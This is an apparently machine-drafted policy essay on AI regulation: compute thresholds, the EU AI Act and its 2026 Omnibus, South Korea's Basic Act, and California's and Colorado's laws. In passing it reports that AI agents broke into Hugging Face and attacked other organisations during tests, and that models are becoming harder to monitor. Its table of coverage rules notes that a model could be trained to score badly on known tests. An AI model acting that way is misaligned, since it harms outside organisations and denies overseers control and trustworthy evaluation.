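Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. A comment on the LessWrong post *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* estimates that the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, with 37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

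The formula covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The EU's total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so it can be higher than the formula's result. Many companies don't publish how much computation they use for training, and the industry has no standard way to measure it, so outsiders have to estimate.

### What breaks the proxy

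*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why compute was once a good proxy for a model's capability. Developers improved their models mainly by making pre-training larger, which took scarce chips and a lot of energy. Governments could see who was doing it and roughly predict how capable the models would be. The link between compute and capability has since weakened.

One reason is that a model can perform better if it does more computing when someone uses it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the main compute thresholds ignore this. In his hypothetical example, a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers immediately, but perhaps only 10^24 if it reasons at length or tries many answers. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, cite estimates that improvements made after training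 can raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. On those figures, the 70-billion-parameter model could perform like one trained with 3.2 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The gains vary by task, so it might match a much larger model at programming but not at biology.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends that any measure of a model's performance include the compute used to run it. This makes sense scientifically but is awkward in a statute. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, but the compute used to run the model depends on what customers do later.

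Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, gives the small model abilities that its own training run would not have given it. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens of training material for the 70-billion-parameter model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP for the trillion tokens. Adding that to the small model's total gives 7.1 × 10^24, still under the EU's threshold. Adding the larger model's own training as well gives 4.5 × 10^25, far above the threshold. A legal definition has to specify which of these totals counts. Fine-tuning someone else's model takes even less compute, typically less than 1 percent of what the original pre-training used, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

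Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. For illustration, if the amount fell by a factor of three each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. Chips also get cheaper, so more developers can afford to exceed any fixed threshold. Winter and Bullock conclude that a compute threshold will probably become both overinclusive and underinclusive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, suggests in its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that this happens quickly. It expects capabilities that appear at the frontier to be widely available in less than a year, in open models that run on a personal computer.

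The most awkward case for compute thresholds is a new flagship model trained with less compute than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to better post-training, the stage that follows pre-training. New methods for teaching models to reason let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's rough example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million and $2 million. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend of earlier GPT models.

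GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Epoch AI estimates that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so those models used less than about 6.3 × 10^25, and a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them. Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, because post-training was growing too fast to remain a small share of total compute, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. If so, a 10^26 threshold may work better for the flagship models of late 2026 than it did for those of 2025, but it would still have failed for a year or two, which is a long time in this field.

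### Dean Ball's objection and the case for a first filter

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024). Laws often apply stricter rules to larger firms, as American banking law does. That causes problems too, but firms generally want to grow. Developers already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason.

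Ball argued that this leaves regulators with two bad options. They can keep raising the threshold to follow the frontier, but then the law covers only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities unregulated. Or they can keep the threshold where it is and end up regulating much of the industry, including many models that nobody considers dangerous.

Ball's point about incentives matters most when the duties are heavy. A company is unlikely to weaken its best model to avoid publishing a safety plan, but it might do so to avoid a licence that takes a year to get. The dilemma is harder to answer, but Ball's case against raising the threshold undervalues early warning. If a dangerous capability appears first in a covered model, testing and reporting could give the government some months to prepare before it spreads. Ball also doubted that rules for the largest companies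 would add much, because they already took safety seriously. A law is partly a safeguard in case that changes. He was willing to keep reporting requirements for the largest training runs, and otherwise preferred to amend existing laws and develop voluntary technical standards.

Pistillo and colleagues similarly want the compute threshold to be a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, and not a finding that a model is dangerous. Compute works well as a filter because developers know in advance how much they will use, cloud providers' billing records can help verify the amount, and academics and small firms rarely use enough to be affected.

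If crossing the threshold only triggers a test, that favors a low threshold, because testing a harmless model costs little and missing a dangerous one could do great harm. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a safety margin to allow for improvements after training. To catch every model that a thirtyfold gain could bring to the level of a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold would have to be 3.3 × 10^24, about where DeepSeek-R1-0528 falls. A threshold that low would cover many more developers, so the first check would have to be cheap.

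The filter also has to be easy to change. Only two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but by Pistillo and colleagues' count more than 200 now do, so a threshold set there would have become far too broad. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold by delegated act, without new legislation. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. By contrast, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

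Even a motivated agency takes time to close a gap in its rules. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia redesigned two of its chips to comply and kept selling them there. The department closed the gap a year later. Winter and Bullock also warn that agencies often treat mandatory reviews as a formality. They recommend stating a rule's purpose in its text so that officials and judges don't mistake the proxy for the goal, though they acknowledge there is little evidence on how well such clauses work.

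### Other ways to decide whom a law covers

Lawmakers could use something other than compute, but every alternative has gaps of its own.

| What decides coverage | What it wrongly includes | What it misses | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large models without dangerous abilities | Distilled models and models that reason longer in use | Train below the line and improve the model afterwards |
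| Developer's revenue or spending | Rich companies with harmless models | Start-ups with few sales; cheap but capable models | Move the model into a separate company |
| Tested capabilities | Models that have memorised test answers | Abilities that testers fail to find | Train the model to do badly on known tests |
| Context of use | Harmless tools in sensitive fields | Theft, secret misuse and use inside the company | Sell the product as general-purpose |
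| Duties on the company | A large developer's harmless models | Small developers and people who modify open models | Split the work among affiliates |

Accountants already measure revenue and spending, and both show who can afford to comply. But a spending limit has the opposite weakness to a compute limit, because as computing gets cheaper, the same money buys a more powerful model, and capable models fall below the limit. California's vetoed SB 1047 required both 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million. If prices had fallen until 10^26 operations cost $50 million, a developer could have used almost twice that many and remained exempt. Requiring both conditions exempts more harmless models but also more dangerous ones, while a law that applies when either condition is met covers more of both.

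Of the alternatives, **tested capabilities** are the most closely tied to the danger itself. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. Pistillo and colleagues point out that small changes in a prompt can change a score, that evaluators can choose among competing tests, and that it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. A developer also can't know before training whether the law will cover its model, so it can't plan its security accordingly. Capability tests therefore work better as a second stage, after an easier measure has identified which models to test.

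**Context of use.** *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that laws should usually target what people do with AI and what results. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and help screen tenants, and each use raises different concerns. These uses mostly have technical features in common, such as the model's size, which is a poor guide to any particular harm. Technical definitions also encourage evasion. EU rules on genetically modified crops covered plants altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which may be at least as risky.

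In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue that a small model in a hospital may do more harm than a huge one in a laboratory, just as inexperienced teenagers driving small cars at 90 miles per hour are more dangerous than careful drivers in big pickup trucks at 10. They would examine whether a model's training data suits its intended use.

That argument is persuasive for hiring, lending and medicine, but much less persuasive for the catastrophes that frontier laws address. Someone planning a biological attack won't declare the use, and a stolen model has no intended customer. Wang and colleagues accept technical proxies if rules about use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms. AI help with making pathogens could plausibly meet all these conditions. Frazier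 and Reddie would also let compute trigger closer scrutiny, so their position is closer to that of Pistillo and colleagues than their title suggests. Like Wang and colleagues, they worry that thresholds will cover harmless climate models. The EU's threshold mostly avoids this problem because it applies only to general-purpose models.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) proposes that frontier laws cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. This approach would have worked well for GPT-5. Its final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A law based on that spending would have kept OpenAI covered whichever model it released. It would also cover experiments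 and internal systems that never become products. Lawmakers would still need a proxy, such as spending, to decide which companies to cover, and they would need to count affiliates together. The main gap is that the law could miss a small developer that gets dangerous capabilities with little spending, for example by distillation. For the next few years, covering the large developers and adding a way to designate others looks like the best of these options.

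### How to test a definition

A legislator's aide or a sceptical reader can test a definition in an afternoon, using public estimates:

1. Write down the harm the law should prevent, without using any of the law's own terms.
2. List about ten real systems. Include the newest flagships, the best open model, a small distilled model, a specialised biology model and some that are clearly harmless.
3. Have one person apply the definition literally and another decide which systems the law ought to cover. Compare their lists.
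4. Add hypothetical systems, such as today's best model rebuilt in two years with a tenth of the compute, or a weak model that becomes much stronger when it reasons for an hour.
5. Look for the cheapest change that would take each dangerous system outside the law. If that change also makes the system safer, the definition is working. If the danger remains, the definition has a loophole.
6. Move the threshold up and down and see whether the mistakes disappear. If a different number fixes them, the law needs an easy way to update the number. If no number does, it needs another proxy.

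The supercomputer rules would have failed the last step, and two of the models above show how a compute threshold can fail it too. Llama 3 70B took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2024. A year later, DeepSeek-R1-0528 took about half as much pre-training compute, and it is far more capable. Unless later training roughly doubled the DeepSeek model's total compute, no compute threshold can cover it and leave out the weaker Llama model. A law meant to cover only the stronger model would need another method, such as letting an agency designate models based on test results.

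## How the AI laws of the European Union and South Korea have worked so far

### From a law about uses to a law about models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI. The draft would have banned a few practices and required providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to check that those systems met set requirements before selling them. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) traces these checks to EU product safety law. They suit a product with one maker and one purpose, but fit badly when one company trains a general model and thousands of others decide how to use it.

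The member states' governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council, noticed this gap in 2022, some months before ChatGPT's release that November. They added a section that treated general-purpose AI much like a high-risk system, according to *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). ChatGPT's release still surprised policymakers, who later created separate rules for general-purpose models, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). In 2023 the European Parliament proposed specific duties for foundation models, meaning large models that other companies build on.

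So lawmakers did respond to evidence about what the technology could do, and the Council responded fairly early. But they had almost no evidence about which duties would make the technology safer.

The duties came largely out of bargaining. On 10 November 2023 the talks stalled because Germany, France and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models (Bareis, 2023). Their joint paper (Germany, France and Italy, 2023) opposed "un-tested norms" and asked for codes of conduct instead, arguing that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology. *AI Act at risk* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, attributed their position to pressure from their own AI companies. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept stricter rules for more powerful models but weakened the rules overall.

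The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* notes that the final law has two categories of general-purpose model, although France and Germany had wanted a single one under self-regulation. Companies can use a code of practice to help show that they comply. The three governments therefore got the code they wanted, but the law also imposes binding duties.

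They reasonably objected that nobody had tried rules of this kind, but their claim that the risk lies in applications looks weaker now. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No customer had applied the model to anything, so a law that regulated only uses would probably not have covered the break-in.

Haste also played a part, because the negotiators wanted to finish before the European elections of 2024. Their last round began at 3 p.m. on 6 December 2023, and by the time they paused 22 hours later they had settled the dispute over foundation models, Agence Europe reported. The rush probably influenced the threshold of 10^25 operations. The Act cites no study for the number, which is a little under half of GPT-4's estimated training compute.

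The number only creates a presumption, though. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) explains that the test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Lawmakers did not rush the rest of the Act, which they had been working on for more than two and a half years.

### What developers of general-purpose models have to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, tell the companies that build on it what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They have to reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and cyberattacks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that publishing a model openly does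 not exempt its provider from these extra duties.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Independent experts wrote the code of practice, which came out on 10 July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is far more specific than the Act. Developers who sign it must examine four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, while Meta refused in 2025.

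The code is easier to update than the Act, but signing it creates no legal presumption of compliance, so a company that follows it still cannot be certain that it has obeyed the law.

### The Omnibus of July 2026

By late 2025, preparations for the older part of the Act, on high-risk systems, were behind schedule. Most of its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies needed technical standards to show that they complied, but the standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would supervise the companies. The Commission had promised guidance by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. FoxxeLabs' *EU Commission Delays Critical AI Act High-Risk System Guidance for Second Time* reports that the Commission missed that deadline and then another.

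In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act. According to the Council of the EU (2026), Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council gave its approval on 29 June. The amending law, known as the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Its main changes were these:

| Subject | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and border control | Duties start 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
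| High-risk AI in products that already have safety rules | Duties start 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support it, with no guaranteed level |
| AI in machinery | AI Act and machinery law both apply | Mainly machinery law, with matching AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
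| Sexual deepfakes made without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban on systems that make them, from 2 December 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, attributes the delay to the late standards and authorities, which it says had created "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". It left the duties on general-purpose models almost unchanged and widened the Commission's power to supervise systems built on those models.

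Critics can fairly call this the repair of a flawed law. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* describes the political deal of 7 May as the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation, and says the machinery exemption followed lobbying by the German chancellor. Lawmakers had fixed a start date for duties that depended on standards nobody had written. They could have avoided this problem by linking the start date to the standards. The Commission suggested doing so in 2025, with the new dates as the latest possible start, but lawmakers preferred fixed dates. The same problem could therefore return in 2027.

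The problem of rules taking effect before their guidance is final has already recurred on a small scale. When the ban on sexual deepfake systems took effect in December, the guidelines explaining it were still a draft open for comment.

The kinder reading is that a legislature noticed a mistake and corrected it. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, notes that lawmakers added two bans. The guide slightly overstates the case in saying that they rolled back nothing already in force, because the Omnibus weakened the duty on staff knowledge, which the law firm CMS notes had applied since February 2025. The correction came within two years of the Act's entry into force, whereas the American computer crime law kept its broad reading for 35 years. The new bans also responded to real harm, because apps that undress people in photographs had spread since 2024.

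Both readings are partly right. The Omnibus is good evidence that EU lawmakers can respond when administration fails, but it can't show how they would respond to evidence that the high-risk rules themselves work badly, because nobody has had to follow those rules yet.

The correction also had drawbacks. Companies could not be sure of a delay until May, three months before the deadline. Those that had prepared on time spent money earlier than they had to, while those that had waited benefited, which may encourage more companies to wait next time.

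The 16-month delay also lets more high-risk systems avoid the rules for years. Under the Act, if a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the duties start, it can keep selling the same type afterwards without new certification, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The delay is hard to reconcile with the Omnibus's claim not to reduce protection, though nobody has estimated the harm.

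### Enforcement since August 2026

In the spring of 2026 the Commission still depended on companies' goodwill. It had no access to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities worried European officials. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its cybersecurity models.

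Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August the Commission gained the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One set, sent to some of the most advanced developers, covered security, outside testing and how developers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their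 training data nor joined informal talks about compliance.

By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had attacked other organisations during tests. Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before they became public, Euronext reports. The AI Office later decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

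On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which happened in Europe, which models caused them, and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She also said, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

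By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any fines or any findings that a developer of general-purpose models had broken the Act. Four months is a short time for such an investigation, so this is weak evidence that the companies complied.

It isn't even certain that the Act covers the attacks. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute its reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which probably explains part of the dispute. Virkkunen says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Commission's case would be easiest for a model that was already on the market when the company tested it. If the exemption does protect tests of unreleased models, the Act doesn't cover some of the most alarming incidents of 2026, and changing the compute threshold wouldn't fix that.

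Staffing is another limit. In June the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, but they have to check companies with far more staff and far better access to the models. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups and researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Omnibus requires the Commission to give the office adequate resources but doesn't define "adequate."

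### What the Act has cost and what it has achieved

Nobody has properly measured the cost of the AI Act, mainly because the most expensive duties have not taken effect. In 2021 the Commission forecast that complying with the original proposal would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, which adds up to roughly 5 to 9 percent of the system's price. Nobody has tested that forecast against actual costs.

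Some industry figures are much larger. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* (심, 2026) reports a speech in which an official of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, cited a study by the consultancy Strand Partners. In that study, European companies spent about 40 percent of their technology budgets on regulatory compliance, and companies unsure of their obligations tended to cut planned AI investment by about 20 percent.

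The first figure can't be the cost of the AI Act, because it seems to cover regulation in general and the study dates from 2025, when few of the Act's duties applied. AWS would also benefit from lighter rules. The second figure is more relevant, because the late standards left companies unsure of their obligations. But companies that already planned to invest less may complain more about uncertainty.

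There is even less evidence that the Act has improved safety. The closest to a benefit is that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission early notice of the incidents. This may have helped officials prepare, but the companies soon published accounts of the incidents anyway, and the Act had not prevented the attacks. The AI Office's questions could lead developers to improve their security, though no company has yet publicly credited the Act with such a change. No study compares the number or severity of incidents with what would have happened without the law.

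### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The law both promotes and regulates the AI industry. Companies must tell users when a service uses generative AI and label what it produces. Providers of "high-impact" AI, used in fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending, must manage its risks and keep people in charge of it. The government's implementing rules add safety duties for models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but Korean press reports said at the outset that no model yet met the criteria.

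The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $22,000, and the government promised to impose none for at least a year. The AWS official called this "the right order" because duties work best once standards and guidance exist. He has an interest in saying so, but the EU's trouble with its standards supports his point. Korea's delay also has an advantage over the EU's, because companies have to start complying and officials can see which rules cause confusion.

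Guidance had not cleared up the confusion after six months. In July, companies were still worried about how to tell whether a system counts as high-impact, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Amendments that took effect that month instead covered public purchasing, where public bodies are asked to consider AI products first, and support for people who have difficulty using AI.

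The South Korean government's spending suggests that safety is a low priority. Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth, gov't barely dips toe* found that only two of 533 government AI projects in 2026 directly addressed harms, and that they received about 0.01% of the 9.9 trillion won budget. This count may be too strict, because an official said that more projects in next year's budget would qualify if AI safety and reliability were included. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) reports that the ethics principles the government announced in August carry no penalties. None of this is direct evidence of how well the Basic Act works, and there is still no good data on what the law costs or whether it has prevented any harm.

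### Scores for the two laws

The EU's Act has two columns because its rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems have had such different histories. The scores are judgments based on the evidence up to early December 2026.

| Question | EU: general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reach the risk? | Fair: covers leading models, but perhaps not tests before release | Good on paper for bias and product safety | Poor for frontier AI; fair for everyday uses |
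| Does it reduce the risk? | Unknown: some early notice of incidents | Not yet: main duties have not started | Unknown |
| Is the cost proportionate? | Probably: most heavy duties fall on large developers | Unknown: only forecasts exist | Probably: duties and fines are light |
| Can the government enforce it? | Fair: strong powers, small staff | Poor so far: standards and authorities are late | Poor: small fines, currently suspended |
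| Can lawmakers correct it? | Good: the Commission can change the threshold and experts can revise the code | Fair: corrected, but days before the deadline | Good: amended within six months, though not on the unclear criteria |

The high-risk timetable is a serious design fault under the definition used for earlier laws, so the AI Act adds to the evidence for pessimism about drafting. The Act hasn't yet caused lasting net harm, because the delay has so far let companies avoid most of its costs, though the public has also missed most of its benefits.

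For South Korea, the more likely failure is a law that does very little but still gives legislators a reason to reject stronger rules. A clear test will come in 2027, when the promised year without fines ends and officials must decide whether to use their powers.

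## How American states wrote and rewrote their AI laws

The EU and South Korea each passed one broad law and later amended it, while American states have passed a series of narrower ones. State legislators read what other states have done, so they can avoid the mistakes in earlier drafts. California's two attempts at a frontier law are a good test of whether they do, because the same senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both bills and committee papers record why legislators made many of the changes.

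### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener's first bill passed both houses in August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. It also covered any version of these models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The aim was to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

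Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Starting in 2026, it would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved annual updates to the compute threshold.

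The most important clause required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such risks. Reasonable care is the standard used in negligence law, so a company could have fully followed its own protocol and still broken the law if a court found the protocol careless.

Critics objected that nobody could know in advance what a court would call reasonable, and that developers who publish their models openly can't control what others do with the copies. The sponsors changed the bill in response to some of the criticism. Early drafts were vague about when a model had contributed to a disaster. Salib (2025) notes in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* that the sponsors then excluded cases such as those where a model merely gave out information available elsewhere. In August 2024, after Anthropic and others proposed changes, Wiener also scrapped a planned regulatory division, removed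 the threat of perjury charges and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still opposed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, analysis for July 2025 hearing). He also argued that a law aimed only at the largest models would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

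That second objection is hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He may have thought a size threshold was good enough for imposing light duties but too crude for heavy ones. He was also under pressure from technology companies and from national Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, who had publicly opposed the bill.

### The expert report and SB 53

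After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study how California should regulate frontier AI. Li, one of the best-known critics of the first bill, helped write the advice for the second. She led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their report came out in June 2025. They later summed up its approach as transparency and "trust but verify" in a statement included in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

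Wiener's second bill, SB 53, began in January 2025 as a measure on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added transparency duties in July, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the experts' report may have encouraged him to do so. The same month, an Assembly committee added more of the experts' recommendations, including a yearly independent audit that would not start until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

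Legislators then narrowed the bill in 13 ways "to address opposition concerns", according to a second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), dated 11 September. The table shows the main provisions at all three stages.

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53 in summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed | Likeliest reason for the final form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
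| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $100 million | The same, with revenue over $500 million | Lobbying |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish and follow a safety protocol | Publish and follow a safety framework | The veto and the expert report |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with published reasons | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment | Political feasibility, then lobbying |
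| Shutting a model down | Developer must be able to | Developer discloses whether it can | No rule | Political feasibility, then lobbying |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None | Lobbying |
| Theft of a model | Developer must report it | Developer must report it | Developer must report it if someone dies or is injured | Lobbying |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $10 million | $1 million | Lobbying |
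| Who can change the threshold | A state agency | The attorney general | The legislature, on a state department's advice | Lobbying |

The evidence for lobbying is the committee's own description of the September changes, while the other reasons are inferences. On this reading, the expert report led California to choose transparency, and lobbying made the duties so light. The clearest example is the audits, which legislators added because the experts favored outside assessment and then dropped because opponents objected. A shortage of competent auditors would have justified a delay, and the bill already delayed the audits until 2030.

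The narrower definition of a reportable incident now looks like a mistake. The July draft required developers to report a loss of control that caused death, injury or financial damage, but the signed law left out financial damage. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. There were no reports of anyone being hurt, so on a plain reading the break-in was not a reportable loss of control. It might still be reportable under a separate category if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe, though that category excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. A developer whose best model is stolen also does not have to tell the state until someone is hurt, when a warning is much less useful.

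The higher revenue limit created another gap. A developer above the compute threshold but below $500 million in revenue must report incidents. However, its public report on a new model only has to cover matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, which don't show whether the model is safe. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product, would have only these lighter duties however powerful its models became.

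At least one change made the law stricter. The July draft defined a catastrophe as more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, and the final law lowered the casualty figure to 50. But the rule on models that developers use internally became weaker. The July draft required developers to publish their assessments of the catastrophic risks from such use, while the final law only requires large developers to send confidential summaries to the state's emergency office. Even so, California's law clearly covers some risks before a model is released, and whether the EU's Act does so is disputed.

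Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, supported SB 53. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025, he still warned that early rules can lock a society into a bad path. The capabilities of new reasoning models had impressed him, which suggests that evidence can persuade a sceptic to support regulation. But SB 53 was also far lighter than SB 1047, which may explain part of his change of mind.

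### Colorado's act that never took effect

Colorado is the strongest state case for the view that first laws are crude. Its 2024 act covered "high-risk" systems, those that make or play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, health care or housing. It required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to guard against discrimination. It also required risk-management programs and yearly impact assessments.

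Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI act in May 2024 despite what he called "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). He objected that the act judged a system by its results regardless of intent, and he asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They tried in 2025 but could agree only to delay the effective date to 30 June 2026.

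In April 2026 a federal court suspended enforcement of Colorado's AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department were challenging the act's constitutionality, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

The new law drops the duty of care, the risk programs and the impact assessments. Companies still have to tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, and to keep records. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes a less noticed improvement. Under the old act, a single company responsible for a harm could have owed the full damages. The new law divides liability by fault and holds developers liable only for uses they intended, advertised or agreed to in a contract. These changes come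 closer to putting the cost on whoever could have prevented the harm.

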